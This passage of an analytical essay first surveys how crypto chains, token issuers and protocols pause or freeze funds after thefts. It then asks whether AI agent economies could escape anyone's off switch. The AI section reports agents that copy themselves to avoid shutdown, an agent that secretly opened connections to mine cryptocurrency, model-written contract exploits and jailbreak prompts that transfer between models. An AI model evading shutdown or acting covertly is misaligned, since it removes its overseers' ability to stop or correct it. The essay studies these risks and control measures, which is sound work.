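| Layer-2 chain | The sequencer's operator | Linea stopped producing blocks, June 2024 | The stop came after 700 ETH had left and lasted about an hour | Ethereum and other chains |
| Layer-2 chain | A security council | Arbitrum seized 30,766 ETH, April 2026 | About two days | Everything on Arbitrum except one wallet's ETH |
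| Chain with few validators | The validators | Cronos stopped and erased its recent history, August 2026 | Stopped within about 2 hours, offline for almost 24 | Other chains |
| Chain whose validators act together | The validators, then a vote | Sui froze and recovered $162 million, May 2025 | The vote ended about a week after the theft | The rest of Sui |
| Ethereum | Most of its miners, users and companies | The fork after the DAO theft, 2016 | 33 days | All other activity |

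### Freezing a token

Most companies that issue dollar tokens can block an address, as Circle did with Tornado Cash. The biggest use of this power came on October 29, 2026, when thieves took about $6.36 billion from wallets belonging to Binance, most of it within about 20 minutes. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) gives the response times recorded by the data firm TRM Labs, counted here from the main theft at 20:24 UTC:

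- After 37 minutes, Tether froze 971.1 million USDT.
- After 40 minutes, Circle froze 823 million USDC.
- After 97 minutes, the payments company Ripple froze 40.5 million of its dollar token, RLUSD.
- After 3 hours and 44 minutes, Arbitrum's security council took 8,426 ETH and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens, together worth about $30 million, out of the thief's wallet.

More freezes quickly followed the first two. Tether and Circle froze more than $2.3 billion within an hour of the alarm, according to Chowdhary's *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (2026). TRM counted $2.7 billion frozen by half past midnight, or 42% of what the thieves took. By comparison, about 3% of the $1.5 billion stolen from the exchange Bybit in 2025 had been frozen weeks after the theft.

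Novaknown attributes the difference to what the thieves stole. Nearly everything stolen from Bybit was ETH, which has no issuer, while much of the Binance money was in tokens that a company could freeze. Ripple's position supports this explanation. The company could freeze its dollar token but not $296 million of stolen XRP, because no company can block that coin.

The thieves rushed to sell the freezable tokens before the issuers could freeze them, and they accepted bad prices to do so. They sold about 325 million USDT for roughly 122,300 ETH, paying about $2,650 per ETH when the market price was between $2,300 and $2,350. The data firm Bitquery estimates that bad prices cost them $119 million across their trades. Arbitrage traders and bots, which look for badly priced trades, collected $59.9 million of this. Block builders and validators collected $29.5 million, and liquidity providers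 $20.2 million.

A freeze can fail even when it comes in time. In November 2025, the company behind a chain called Sonic froze a suspected thief's accounts within two hours. The freeze blocked transfers sent by those accounts, but the thief had signed permissions that let another address move the tokens, and 78.5% of the money got away, according to Elem and Talmon.

Circle and Tether can also pause every transfer of their tokens on Ethereum, using a function in each token's contract. If Circle did this, every trade in a USDC pool would fail, and nobody could repay or liquidate a USDC loan. This is the closest thing Ethereum has to a market-wide switch, because so many pools and loans depend on these two tokens, but bots could still trade ETH against other tokens. A full pause is an unlikely response to a single theft, because the issuer would be stopping its own product for every customer.

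### Pausing a protocol

Many lending and exchange protocols give emergency powers to a small group. Aave's "guardians" can pause one market or the whole protocol for a limited time without waiting for token holders to vote. Aave froze the affected markets after the Binance theft, but by then the thieves had used one of their wallets to deposit 60 million USDT and borrow about 19,760 ETH against it.

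Radiant Capital, a lending protocol, shows how long it can take to pause a protocol that runs on several chains. At 15:46 UTC one day in October 2024, thieves who had compromised its signers' hardware began draining it. Radiant's council had paused it on all three affected chains by 17:40, but about $50 million was already gone.

In November 2025, thieves exploited the same flaw in two versions of pools on the exchange Balancer. Balancer had given each pool a pause function that expired after a fixed period, so that users would eventually not have to trust anyone. The period had ended for the older pools, so nobody could pause them, and the thieves emptied them. The newer pools were still within their period, and pausing them contained the loss. An expiry date makes sense if the code has no serious flaws left by then, but nobody at Balancer could be sure of that.

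Some protocols have no pause switch. When an attacker drained $197 million from the lending protocol Euler in March 2023, its managers had no immediate way to intervene and had to negotiate for the money's return.

### Stopping a layer-2 chain

On June 2, 2024, a thief stole about $6.8 million from Velocore, an exchange on the layer-2 chain Linea. Linea's team could not reach Velocore's developers in the middle of the night, and the exchange was still vulnerable. Unchained (2024) reports that 700 ETH had already left through a bridge, a service that moves tokens between chains. The team stopped the sequencer for about an hour and blocked the thief's addresses. According to The Block's *Linea reaffirms decentralization plan after deliberately pausing block production amid Velocore hack*, the team acted partly because the thief had started selling a large amount of stolen tokens for ETH.

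One company, Consensys, controlled Linea and could halt the chain without a vote or outside approval. When it did so for an hour in response to the Velocore exploit, every bot on Linea stopped, whether or not it had anything to do with Velocore. Web3 is Going Just Great's *Velocore decentralized exchange exploited for $6.8 million, Linea blockchain halts in response* quotes Linea's goal of eventually giving up the power to halt block production and block addresses.

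Arbitrum's security council has a more precise tool. After a thief stole $292 million in April 2026 from Kelp DAO, which issues the rsETH token, the council took 30,766 ETH from the thief's wallet on Arbitrum. That was worth about $71.1 million, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). ETH has no issuer that can freeze it, so the council changed the chain itself. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes the steps:

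1. The council replaced the contract on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum with a version that could imitate any sender.
2. It sent a message that appeared to come from the thief and moved the ETH to an address from which only a further governance decision can release it.
3. It restored the original contract.

All three steps took place in a single transaction, and everyone else on Arbitrum could keep trading.

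The council can also disable a single feature before an attack happens. On October 2, 2026, it stopped developers from activating new contracts in Stylus, a system for writing contracts in additional programming languages, because it feared AI-assisted attacks. Existing contracts kept working (Chae, 2026, *아비트럼, AI 공격 우려에 스타일러스 신규 활성화 차단…기존 계약은 그대로 작동*, "Arbitrum blocks new Stylus activations over fears of AI attacks; existing contracts keep working").

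### When a chain's validators agree to stop

A chain can be easy to stop if it has few validators or if they tend to follow the same company. BNB Chain's validators agreed to stop producing blocks in October 2022 after someone exploited the chain's bridge for about $570 million. Berachain's validators coordinated a halt in November 2025.

Cronos went further in August 2026 by halting its chain and reversing most of a theft. An attacker had driven up the price of a thinly traded token, used it as collateral on the lending platform Tectonic, and borrowed more than $75 million. White explains in *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft* that the halt was easy to arrange because the exchange Crypto.com controlled many of the chain's relatively few validators. Daodu (2026) reports in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit* that the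 validators then discarded 11,000 blocks, nearly two hours of history. The attacker kept only about $6 million, which had already reached Ethereum.

Erasing history also harms people who had nothing to do with the theft. Suppose a searcher bought tokens on Cronos during those two hours and sold an equal amount on a centralised exchange. The rollback cancelled the purchase, but the exchange had no reason to cancel the sale, so the searcher was left short of the tokens. Atomic arbitrage avoids this problem because the rollback undoes both trades.

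The Cosmos Hub, another chain, has stopped twice in the past few months. In September 2026 someone spent $20,200 on voting tokens for a nearly abandoned chain called Neutron and won control of applications holding $9.5 million. The Cosmos Hub's validators paused their whole chain for about 24 hours and moved 1.73 million of its coins out of the attacker's wallet, but $1.8 million reached Ethereum, according to White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*. The validators stopped the chain again around the end of November to repair a flaw that nobody had exploited. CoinLab's *Cosmos Hub validators halt chain to patch a vulnerability* (2026) reported that the restart was planned for 11:00 UTC on December 1.

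Halting one chain may leave other ways to move funds. In September 2026, somebody withdrew about 4,000 bitcoin, worth some $320 million, from the Liquid Network, a chain linked to Bitcoin. Liquid's developer, Blockstream, halted the network and also asked exchanges to suspend deposits and withdrawals of Liquid's bitcoin token (White, *Blockstream pauses Liquid Network*).

Validators can also act against a few accounts without stopping everyone. In May 2025, thieves took $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on Sui. Sui's validators trapped $162 million of it by refusing to process transactions from two of the thieves' addresses. Sui's coin holders then voted on a software change that would move the money without the thieves' signatures, and 90.9% of the stake voted yes. The refusal worked because practically all of Sui's validators took part. The same refusal by half of Ethereum's builders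 would only have delayed the thieves by seconds.

The chain Flow used both methods in December 2025. Its validators halted the network after someone created counterfeit tokens and extracted about $3.9 million. When the chain resumed, they restricted 1,060 accounts, less than 0.01% of the total, and kept everyone else's transactions.

### Ethereum in 2016 and 2023

Ethereum's users once reversed a theft, but it took them more than a month. The DAO was an investment fund run by a smart contract. On June 17, 2016, an attacker began using a flaw in the contract to move out about 3.6 million ETH, roughly 4% of all ETH at the time. The fund's rules kept the attacker from spending it for several weeks, which gave users time to argue about what to do.

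The first plan was for miners to refuse any transaction that moved the stolen ETH. Developers dropped it after researchers showed that attackers could flood miners with transactions that took effort to check but paid no fee. The developers then wrote a new version of Ethereum's software that moved the ETH into a refund contract. Miners, exchanges and users each had to decide whether to install it. Most did, and the change took effect on July 20. A minority kept running the old version, which is still a separate chain called Ethereum Classic.

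The fork changed only the ETH affected by the theft. Other transactions continued throughout, so it was a slow, collective reversal rather than a pause. The fork also depended on the thief being unable to move the money. The Binance thieves converted hundreds of millions of dollars into ETH within hours, and a month later an Ethereum fork would have had to take ETH from people who had since bought it.

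Ethereum's users have not repeated the fork, although later thefts were much larger in dollars. The Binance thieves still held more than 420,000 ETH when TRM made its count, only about 0.35% of all ETH. A smaller share of holders has a direct interest in a reversal than at the time of the fork, and far more trades, loans and tokens now depend on the existing transaction history.

Ethereum came closest to a general stop in May 2023, by accident. A block becomes final when validators with two-thirds of the staked ETH have voted for it, and validators who replaced it after that would lose a large part of their deposits. On May 11, finality stopped for about 25 minutes, and the next day it stopped for more than an hour. Two widely used validator programs, Prysm and Teku, had become overloaded while processing old votes, and many validators fell behind.

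Some slots stayed empty, but new blocks kept arriving, and bots could keep competing for places in them. They faced a somewhat higher risk that the network would replace a recent block. Finality returned both times before most operators had installed a fix.

### What a deliberate stop would take today

To stop Ethereum, a group would have to keep almost every validator from proposing blocks. Even with 99% of validators gone, a block would still arrive every 20 minutes on average. That would ruin most arbitrage, but transactions would still go through.

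The strikers would also lose money, because the protocol's penalty for not voting during a loss of finality starts small and grows. Their remaining deposit after t epochs of 6.4 minutes is approximately:

```
deposit remaining = starting deposit × e^(−t² / 2^25)
```

If half of all validators stopped voting, the other half couldn't make blocks final again until they held two-thirds of the remaining stake. They would reach that share once the validators that stopped had lost half of their deposits, after about 4,800 epochs, or three weeks. If 40% stopped, it would take about two weeks, and they would lose a quarter of their deposits.

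Fewer people would have to agree to a pause than there are validators, because large staking companies each run many thousands of them. These companies compete with one another and are in different countries, so no single court can give orders to all of them. Even so, if the biggest ones stopped validating together, they could halt finality, as the software failure did in 2023.

The three largest block builders could disrupt searchers more easily than they could stop the chain. If all three shut down, validators could assemble blocks themselves from the mempool, but searchers would lose the private channels that carry most of their bids. They would have to find other builders or go back to bidding in public.

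A software update could also stop the market, just as one carried out the DAO refund. Several independent teams write Ethereum's validator programs, and operators choose whether to install each update. If operators disagreed, the chain might split into two copies, each with its own version of every USDC balance. Circle holds enough dollars to back only one set of balances, so its choice of which copy to honour would greatly affect every lending protocol and trading bot.

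### Bots act in seconds, pauses take minutes to weeks

Elem and Talmon collected 705 thefts and failures from 2016 to 2026 and examined 52 interventions closely. The table converts the interventions' response times into Ethereum's 12-second slots and compares them with the theft from sBOLD in November 2026.

| Event | Time | Ethereum slots |
|---|---|---|
| One arbitrage | Up to 12 seconds | 1 |
| Emptying the sBOLD vault | 8 minutes 12 seconds | 41 |
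| Typical pause by a few key holders | About 30 minutes | 150 |
| Typical pause by a council | 60–90 minutes | 300–450 |
| Gnosis Chain's fork to recover $9.4 million, December 2025 | About 30 days | 216,000 |

These times start with the first credible alert, so they make the slower cases look faster than they were. The theft of $625 million from the Ronin bridge in 2022 went unnoticed for six days.

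A pause half an hour after a theft can still save money, because stealing tokens is usually quicker than getting rid of them. The Binance thieves had emptied the main wallets before Tether acted, but they still held 971 million USDT in one place. For the same reason, a halt works much better against a thief who needs to sell or bridge a large amount than against an arbitrage bot, which completes its trades within one transaction.

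Pausing often saves little. Elem and Talmon found that the median intervention saved only 10% of the money at risk when it paused a whole protocol or chain, and 25.8% when it targeted one feature or account. This is weak evidence that targeted interventions work better, because the averages were much closer, at 40.4% and 43.5%, and the researchers chose the 52 cases for the quality of their records. It does suggest that a broad halt has no clear advantage to make up for the extra disruption.

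Only an automatic check can match a bot's speed. In January 2026 Linea added one to its sequencer. A protocol's developers write rules that must always hold, for example that a healthy loan must not become open to liquidation within a single transaction. The sequencer simulates each transaction and drops any that would break a rule. Elem and Talmon write that this produces no false alarms, but that is true only if the rules are right, because a badly written one could block an unusual but legitimate transaction. The check also needs an operator that sees every transaction first, which Ethereum doesn't have.

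### What a partial pause can break

Prices keep moving elsewhere while a protocol or chain is closed. After the Binance theft, the exchange suspended deposits, so customers who had borrowed to trade could not add collateral. Binance kept liquidating their positions but pledged to compensate them.

On a lending protocol, take the earlier example of a $15,000 loan against 10 ETH, and suppose ETH has fallen to $1,800:

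```
health factor with no repayment:     18,000 × 0.8 / 15,000 = 0.96
health factor after repaying $1,000: 18,000 × 0.8 / 14,000 = 1.03
```

A borrower with $1,000 to spare can keep the loan safe by repaying part of it. If the managers have blocked repayments but not liquidations, the borrower can't do this, and a bot repays half the debt and takes its $375 bonus. If they have blocked both and ETH keeps falling, the lenders may face a loss that a small repayment would have prevented.

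*Axient* (2026), a design for a market in leveraged bets on events, sensibly has developers label every function by whether it adds risk, so that a pause blocks only the functions that do. On a lending protocol, this would stop new loans but leave repayments open. The pause must also reach every part of the system at once, or someone could take on the same risk through a part that is still running. If the pause cancels a customer's standing orders, the system can't count on those orders to limit losses.

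It is hard to decide whether a pause should cover withdrawals. Leaving them open during a crisis favours depositors who withdraw first, but blocking them traps money that people may need to save a position on another chain.

A sequencer halt creates a different problem because arbitrage accumulates while no blocks are produced. In Anchuri and colleagues' formula, the expected value of an arbitrage is proportional to the time since the last auction, apart from sudden price jumps. An hour-long halt therefore leaves as much expected arbitrage as 1,800 ordinary two-second blocks, and bots can collect it all in the first block after the restart. Liquidity providers bear that loss because they can't withdraw during the halt. Operators could at least reduce the wave of liquidations that follows a pause by allowing repayments and collateral deposits first.

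### Are the switches worth having?

The case for these switches rests on the large sums they have saved. Cronos limited a theft of more than $75 million to about $6 million, and Sui's validators saved nearly three-quarters of what the Cetus thieves took. A council at StakeWise, which issues tokens for staked ETH, destroyed $20.7 million of stolen tokens and issued replacements without affecting other users. Without a switch, most of that money would probably have been unrecoverable.

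People with the power to pause trading or freeze tokens may not use it impartially. In March 2025, Hyperliquid's validators delisted a futures contract on a token called JELLY and settled it at a price that spared the exchange's backstop fund a loss. World Liberty Financial, which froze stolen dollar tokens after the Binance theft, has also blocked $107 million of its own token belonging to crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun. Innocent people can also lose access to their funds by accident. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, points out that hackers didn't own all the wallets that the issuers targeted.

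Broad halts strand many more people. DL News reported that users had moved almost $1.2 billion to Linea and could not use it while the sequencer was off. The theft that prompted the halt was less than 1% of that amount. When Cronos and the Cosmos Hub halted, their users had to wait about a day.

Attackers can target a pause switch. Nine of the 12 members of Arbitrum's council can change the chain's core contracts immediately, so a thief with nine of their keys could impersonate any user. The attacker at Neutron bought enough votes for $20,200 and didn't need to steal any keys.

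Using a switch once also makes it harder to stay neutral afterwards. In the discussion below Arbitrum's announcement, most participants approved of the Kelp DAO seizure, but several asked when the council may act and whether the authorities had requested the seizure. Six months later the council acted again, freezing money for Binance. The vote on releasing that money passed its quorum in early December, with 160.6 million tokens in favour against a threshold of 150 million, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). By then the money had been frozen for more than a month.

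Elem and Talmon put these considerations into a formula for the expected cost of a switch:

```
cost of distrust + chance of attack × (response time × loss per minute + disruption)
```

Suppose a protocol has a 2% chance each year of an attack that would cost $2 million a minute. A few key holders would respond in 30 minutes and a council in 75. Responding 45 minutes sooner saves an expected 0.02 × 45 × $2 million, or $1.8 million a year. The protocol should choose the council if relying on a few key holders would cost it more than that in lost business.

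The formula assumes that losses continue until someone intervenes. If the attack empties the protocol in eight minutes, the key holders and the council would both act too late, so choosing one over the other would not reduce losses. The formula also treats disruption as a one-off cost, although blocking repayments does more harm the longer prices fall. Elem and Talmon acknowledge that nobody can measure the costs of distrust and disruption precisely.

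In a comparison of actual cases, councils saved an average of 54.4% of the money at risk and key holders saved 38.0%, but the sample includes only nine council cases, and key holders may face faster attacks. A council with a narrow, published mandate still seems the best compromise for most protocols, with automatic checks added where a theft could finish in one transaction. After StakeWise's managers recovered the money, they took the further precaution of starting a vote to give up the power they had just used.

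### Which chains are unhaltable?

The operator of a layer-2 chain with a single sequencer, such as Linea, Base or Arbitrum, can stop every bot on it. Validators can also stop a chain together, as those of BNB Chain, Cronos, the Cosmos Hub, Berachain and Flow have deliberately done. Sui's validators haven't needed to stop their chain, but they froze two addresses and moved the money, which takes the same kind of coordination.

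Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchains in which 16 had built-in functions for freezing funds and another 19 were judged able to add them easily. These counts understate how many chains people could stop, because validators can halt a chain without such a function by agreeing to switch off their computers.

Solana is harder to classify. Its validators have had to restart the network together after software failures, one of which stopped it for about five hours in February 2024. These outages show that Solana can stop, but not that any group of validators could deliberately stop it against the wishes of the rest.

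Ethereum and Bitcoin best fit the word "unhaltable", though Bitcoin has far less of this kind of trading. No company, council or court can stop Ethereum's blocks, and even if half of its validators stopped working, the blocks would only slow down. A large enough majority could still change the chain, as it did in 2016, so "unhaltable" means that no small group can halt it. This applies to the chain and to trades in ETH itself. Most bots on Ethereum also trade USDC or USDT, and those trades can continue only as long as Circle and Tether allow them.

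## How far does this precedent apply to economies of AI agents?

Searcher bots show that competing programs can trade for years in a market that nobody can pause as a whole. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a payment account. Many of these agents rely on a few companies' models and on rented computers, so the bots are weaker evidence that AI agents would be as hard to stop. The bots' history is most useful for showing how people can influence such a market without commanding it, through its rules, its fees and the intermediaries its participants need.

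### The argument from precedent

The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone can run a searcher bot on a public blockchain without permission.
2. No single party operates all the bots or the chain on which they compete.
3. The bots react to one another faster than a person could step in.
4. They all face the same published rules, which the chain enforces automatically.
5. Bots have competed on Ethereum since at least 2018, and nobody has stopped them all.

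Therefore, an economy of AI agents with the first four features could also last for years without anyone being able to stop it.

One example is enough to show that a market of machines that no single operator can pause is possible, but it is little evidence of how likely such markets are. The example is also narrower than the premises imply, because it excludes layer-2 chains with a single operator and depends on the issuers of dollar tokens.

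Writers on AI agents have made parts of this argument, often with stock markets in mind. They do not conclude from the bots' survival that an AI economy would also survive.

### What others have taken from automated trading

The usual example is the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when US stocks lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use it to illustrate feedback loops, in which each program's reaction sets off further reactions. They note that later research found that high-frequency trading programs did not cause the crash but contributed to it. Competition forces traders to use programs that act faster than their human overseers, and Hammond and colleagues expect the same pressure wherever fast AI agents compete.

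Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, mainly at Google DeepMind, draw on the same crash in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025). They call a set of markets where AI agents trade with one another a "sandbox economy", which is permeable to the extent that events inside it affect the human economy and vice versa. They expect a large and highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless people deliberately design something else. No single actor controls how permeable it becomes, so limiting the damage from a crash would take collective action. They propose using blockchains mainly for payments, identity and records.

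According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), AI agents would create fast feedback outside high-frequency trading. If millions of shoppers used buying agents, one seller's small price cut could send a large share of them to that seller at once.

The flash crash is a good precedent for the speed of machine markets, but not for a market that no one can pause, because stock exchanges have operators and trading stopped briefly during the crash. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require similar pauses in interactions between AI systems. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes automatic "circuit breakers" in tiers, from higher transaction costs for particular agents up to a pause on all non-essential agent activity. These proposals need someone who can impose the pause on everyone, and Ethereum's history shows that such a party is hard to find in a market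 that began without one.

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, argue that blockchains give a harmful agent three advantages: nobody can easily block or reverse its payments, its owner can be hard to identify, and a smart contract can pay accomplices automatically. In their main example, an owner tells an agent to increase its holdings, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a contract that nobody can delete. The scheme could keep taking victims' money after someone shut down the agent.

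Marino and Juels recognise that exchanges and token issuers can still intervene. The freezes after the Binance theft suggest this control is stronger than they imply, at least for dollar tokens. An agent that kept its money in ETH would fit their description much better.

### Can language models do a searcher's work?

A language model is usually too slow to choose an arbitrage while rivals are bidding for it. *EVAGE* (Wen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having a model write the bot beforehand. One agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 coordinates three others, which collect data on past trades, write the bot's trading logic, and test the result on a simulated copy of the chain. The finished bots contain no language model, and many can plan a trade within a few milliseconds.

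The system reproduced six trading strategies from published research, and human experts reviewed the code. The system then generated five variants and adapted strategies to other exchanges and chains. Wen and colleagues tested the bots on more than 1.5 million past blocks from each of Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain. They report spending less than $60 on the model.

The bots' earnings are much less certain. The tests assume unlimited capital, no competitors and no payments to builders, although those payments take most of a searcher's revenue in highly competitive arbitrage. Wen and colleagues describe the figures as upper bounds. Their main illustration also has a problem with prices. A user sold a large amount of ETH to a Uniswap pool, and one of the new bots then spent 1,904,211 USDC there to buy 733.36 ETH:

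```
pool price just before the user's sale:   about $2,596 per ETH
average price the bot paid:               about $2,597 per ETH
daily rate used to calculate the profit:  about $2,876 per ETH
```

Wen and colleagues report a profit of 71 ETH, but almost all of it comes from using the daily rate. At the pool's price before the sale, the bot's ETH was worth slightly less than the bot had paid. The older strategy spent only 238,026 USDC and would have gained about $2,200 on the same basis. A pool this busy rarely stays 10% away from the market price, so the apparent improvement probably made the trade worse.

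The five variants were also modest inventions. Each combined a known trade with an existing method for choosing its size, and the method worked badly on some exchanges because it assumed that profit rises to a single peak. EVAGE is good evidence that a model can write working bots cheaply, which lowers the cost of entering the market, but it doesn't show that those bots could beat Wintermute.

The evidence that models can find flaws in contracts is stronger. Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested this in a study published in December 2025 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. They gave AI agents the code of real contracts and a simulated copy of the blockchain, so nothing ran on a live chain. Each agent had an hour to write a program that took at least 0.1 ETH, or 0.1 of the equivalent coin on another chain.

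| What the models had to attack | Contracts | Successful attacks | Simulated takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts that people had attacked between 2020 and 2025 | 405 | 207 | $550.1 million |
| Only those attacked after the models' training data ended | 34 | 19 | $4.6 million |
| Recent contracts with no known flaw | 2,849 | 2 | $3,694 |

The first result may partly reflect memory, because the models could have read about old attacks during training. The second reduces that problem, although two of the contracts supplied 92% of the money. The third is the closest to a searcher's work, because the models weren't told where to look. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both found the same two flaws. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, so its profit would have been $218 before other expenses.

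The profit was tiny, but the flaws were real, and someone else independently exploited one of them four days later, taking about $1,000. Xiao and colleagues also found that the amount of model output needed for a successful attack had fallen by about two-thirds in under six months. Newer models are more capable. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's later Mythos model as proof that AI can find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. Arbitrum's security council was worried enough about AI-assisted attacks to block a type of new contract in October 2026.

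AI agents can be targets for searchers as well as searchers themselves, and *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) raises both possibilities. *When AI Agents Meet MEV* (Ye, Xu and Wu, 2026) models an agent that trades between chains by fixed rules. A rival can learn the rules from the agent's past trades and buy ahead of it, much as a bot on Base learned to predict three wallets' purchases. Moving tokens across a bridge makes this easier, because the transfer is visible on the first chain for an average of 242 seconds before the agent can trade on the second.

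The agent can defend itself by varying the timing and size of its trades. In the model, the cost of varying trade size grows with the square of the variation, so a little randomness costs little. In simulations, moderate randomness more than halved the agent's exposure to such attacks and reduced its profit only modestly. Ye and colleagues used real prices to set up these simulations but did not observe AI searchers in a live market.

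### Open entry, and the cost of staying

The first premise holds well for payments. An AI agent can't show a bank an identity document, but it needs only a pair of cryptographic keys to hold and send money on a blockchain, as *The Agent Economy* (2026) points out. But the sums are still small. According to Ye and colleagues, AI agents had made more than 140 million such payments by early 2026, worth $43 million in total, or about 31 cents each.

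An agent that consults a model before each decision has a harder time staying in business. Xiao and colleagues spent an average of $1.22 each time GPT-5 examined a contract. The arbitrage bot on Base failed about 350 times for every success, so at that price it would have spent about $427 on failures per success. Examining a contract is a different job from checking a price, but the comparison shows why someone would use a model to write a bot and then run the bot without it.

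*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) calls agents that cover their own costs "a near-term possibility". *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative design paper, describes an early experiment called Spore.fun, launched in 2024, in which language-model agents hold their own wallets, sell tokens to pay their running costs and create successors.

Such an agent would be hard to shut down if it could also move itself to new computers. Allen and colleagues report that models have copied themselves on a single machine. As of August 2026, models still couldn't complete every step of setting up a copy on outside computers. Identity checks were a particular obstacle, so an agent that can freely use a blockchain may still be unable to rent a server.

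### Would AI agents have a common operator?

An agent described as unstoppable may still have an off switch. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) presents an agent on Solana whose on-chain program nobody has been able to change since August 2, 2026. The agent still needs Solana to keep producing blocks, money in its wallet, a computer to prove that each of its steps is valid, and a signed report on its surroundings. Its operator runs the computer and holds the signing key, so the operator can stop the agent at any time, just as a searcher bot's operator can stop the bot.

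The larger difference is who supplies the agents. Searchers write their own narrow programs, and no single company makes decisions for all of them. But thousands of AI agents with different owners may depend on the same model, and the company that runs it could cut them all off at once, which no block builder can do to searchers. If a few companies ran the models behind most agents, the second premise would fail in practice, even though no one had meant to create a common operator.

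A large company could stop agents by refusing to serve them its model, but only while they couldn't easily replace it. Anyone with enough computing power can run a model that its developer has released for download. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* also describes networks of independently owned computers that sell access to models. An agent that switched to one of these models might lose some ability but keep operating.

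The three leading block builders won their position by offering searchers what they wanted. AI agents may come to depend on a few model suppliers, payment services or marketplaces for similar reasons. Those 140 million agent payments were in USDC, so a single company, its issuer Circle, could already freeze the balances used to make them.

Identity checks could create another chokepoint. Tomašev and colleagues propose digital credentials that would prove an agent's record, and suggest that regulators could revoke them or even ban transactions with unregistered agents. Marketplaces would then have a reason to turn away agents without credentials. But if only some did, an agent could try another marketplace, much as Tornado Cash users got past the relays that filtered them. The agent would probably fail only if its task was urgent.

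### Speed and shared mistakes

AI agents could act faster than humans can intervene, even if they were slower than arbitrage bots. An agent that took ten seconds per decision could make about 180 decisions in the half hour that a few key holders typically need to pause a protocol.

Tomašev and colleagues therefore want automated overseers to watch the market, freeze suspicious transactions and pass difficult cases to people. Allen and colleagues suggest spending limits and circuit breakers that suspend an agent's permissions when it suddenly spends much faster than usual. These resemble the automatic check in Linea's sequencer and would have the same weakness, because they work only if someone can see each action before it takes effect. An agent's owner could build the limits into its wallet, but a hostile owner would leave them out.

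A shared model adds a danger that searchers mostly don't face. When one arbitrage bot misses a trade, a rival takes it. AI agents that use the same model could all make the same mistake together. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of doing something harmful on a given day:

| Cause of the harm | Average number of harmful agents per day | What a typical 100 days would look like |
|---|---|---|
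| A separate fault in each agent | 10 | About 10 every day, rarely more than 20 |
| One fault in a model they all use | 10 | None on 99 days, then all 1,000 on one day |

Testing each agent individually would give the same result in both cases. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj, 2026) argues that regulators should therefore study the whole population. Keeping groups of agents apart can limit how far a failure spreads, but removing its source requires preventing the original fault or ending the shared dependence. Prompts that defeat one model's safeguards often work on others (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*), which is some evidence that the problem extends beyond a single model.

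The nearest example of a mass shutdown among searchers is March 2020, when MakerDAO lost money because useful bots stopped at the same time. A model company that cut off every agent to contain a fault could cause similar damage if other people relied on some of them.

### What shared rules can and can't do

The best case for the precedent is that rules changed the bots' behaviour even though nobody could give them orders. Base couldn't tell its speculative bots to leave and didn't know who owned most of them, but their share of the chain's gas fell sharply after Base began raising its minimum gas price. Hammond and colleagues suggest using a system like congestion pricing to limit how many AI agents interact. The searchers' response is evidence that such charges can work on thousands of unidentified programs, although a volatile market can outweigh the charge.

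Allen and colleagues explain why AI agents might be suited to trading on a blockchain. People often rely on unwritten rules when they trade, but an agent may not follow them. A blockchain has to produce acceptable results even when every participant takes the rules literally and pursues its own interest, which is a sensible standard for an agent market too. This standard puts a heavy burden on whoever writes the rules, because participants can do harm without breaking them. Sandwich bots, for example, follow Ethereum's rules when they make users' trades worse.

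Searchers are easier to influence than AI agents because nearly all of them want profit and must use the chain to get it. If a fee makes a trade unprofitable, the bot's owner has a reason to stop making that trade. An agent with another goal might pay the fee or reach its goal without using the chain. It might also change its methods without its owner asking. Marino and Juels cite a case in which Alibaba researchers found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to.

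AI agents also take actions that no shared ledger can undo. A blockchain can cancel a failed arbitrage, but not an email, a delivery or work that a person has already done. Even on a blockchain, atomicity doesn't protect an agent from giving a valid but mistaken instruction. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) states that "Blockchain does not make agents trustworthy." A spending limit or a required second signature could have stopped the transfer, but someone would have had to set it up beforehand.

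### What the bots' survival proves

Ethereum's searchers have survived partly because few people with power over the chain have wanted to remove them. Validators earn fees from searchers' bids, and lending protocols need searchers to close risky loans. In eight years, no government or large group of validators has tried to stop them all, so their ability to withstand such an attempt is untested.

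Choosing Ethereum as the precedent also favours the argument. Searchers on Cronos and Linea worked much the same way until their chains halted. An economy of AI agents on one company's platform would be closer to Linea, whatever the agents were like. An agent economy would resemble Ethereum only if independent operators ran every layer that the agents couldn't easily replace, including the supply of models and computing power.

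A crash among searchers mostly hurts people who hold crypto, but a failure in an economy of AI agents could interrupt deliveries or payroll, so governments would have more reason to intervene. But more people would also depend on the agents, so stopping them all would do more harm. Pausing liquidations on Aave would pose the same problem on a small scale, because lenders rely on them.
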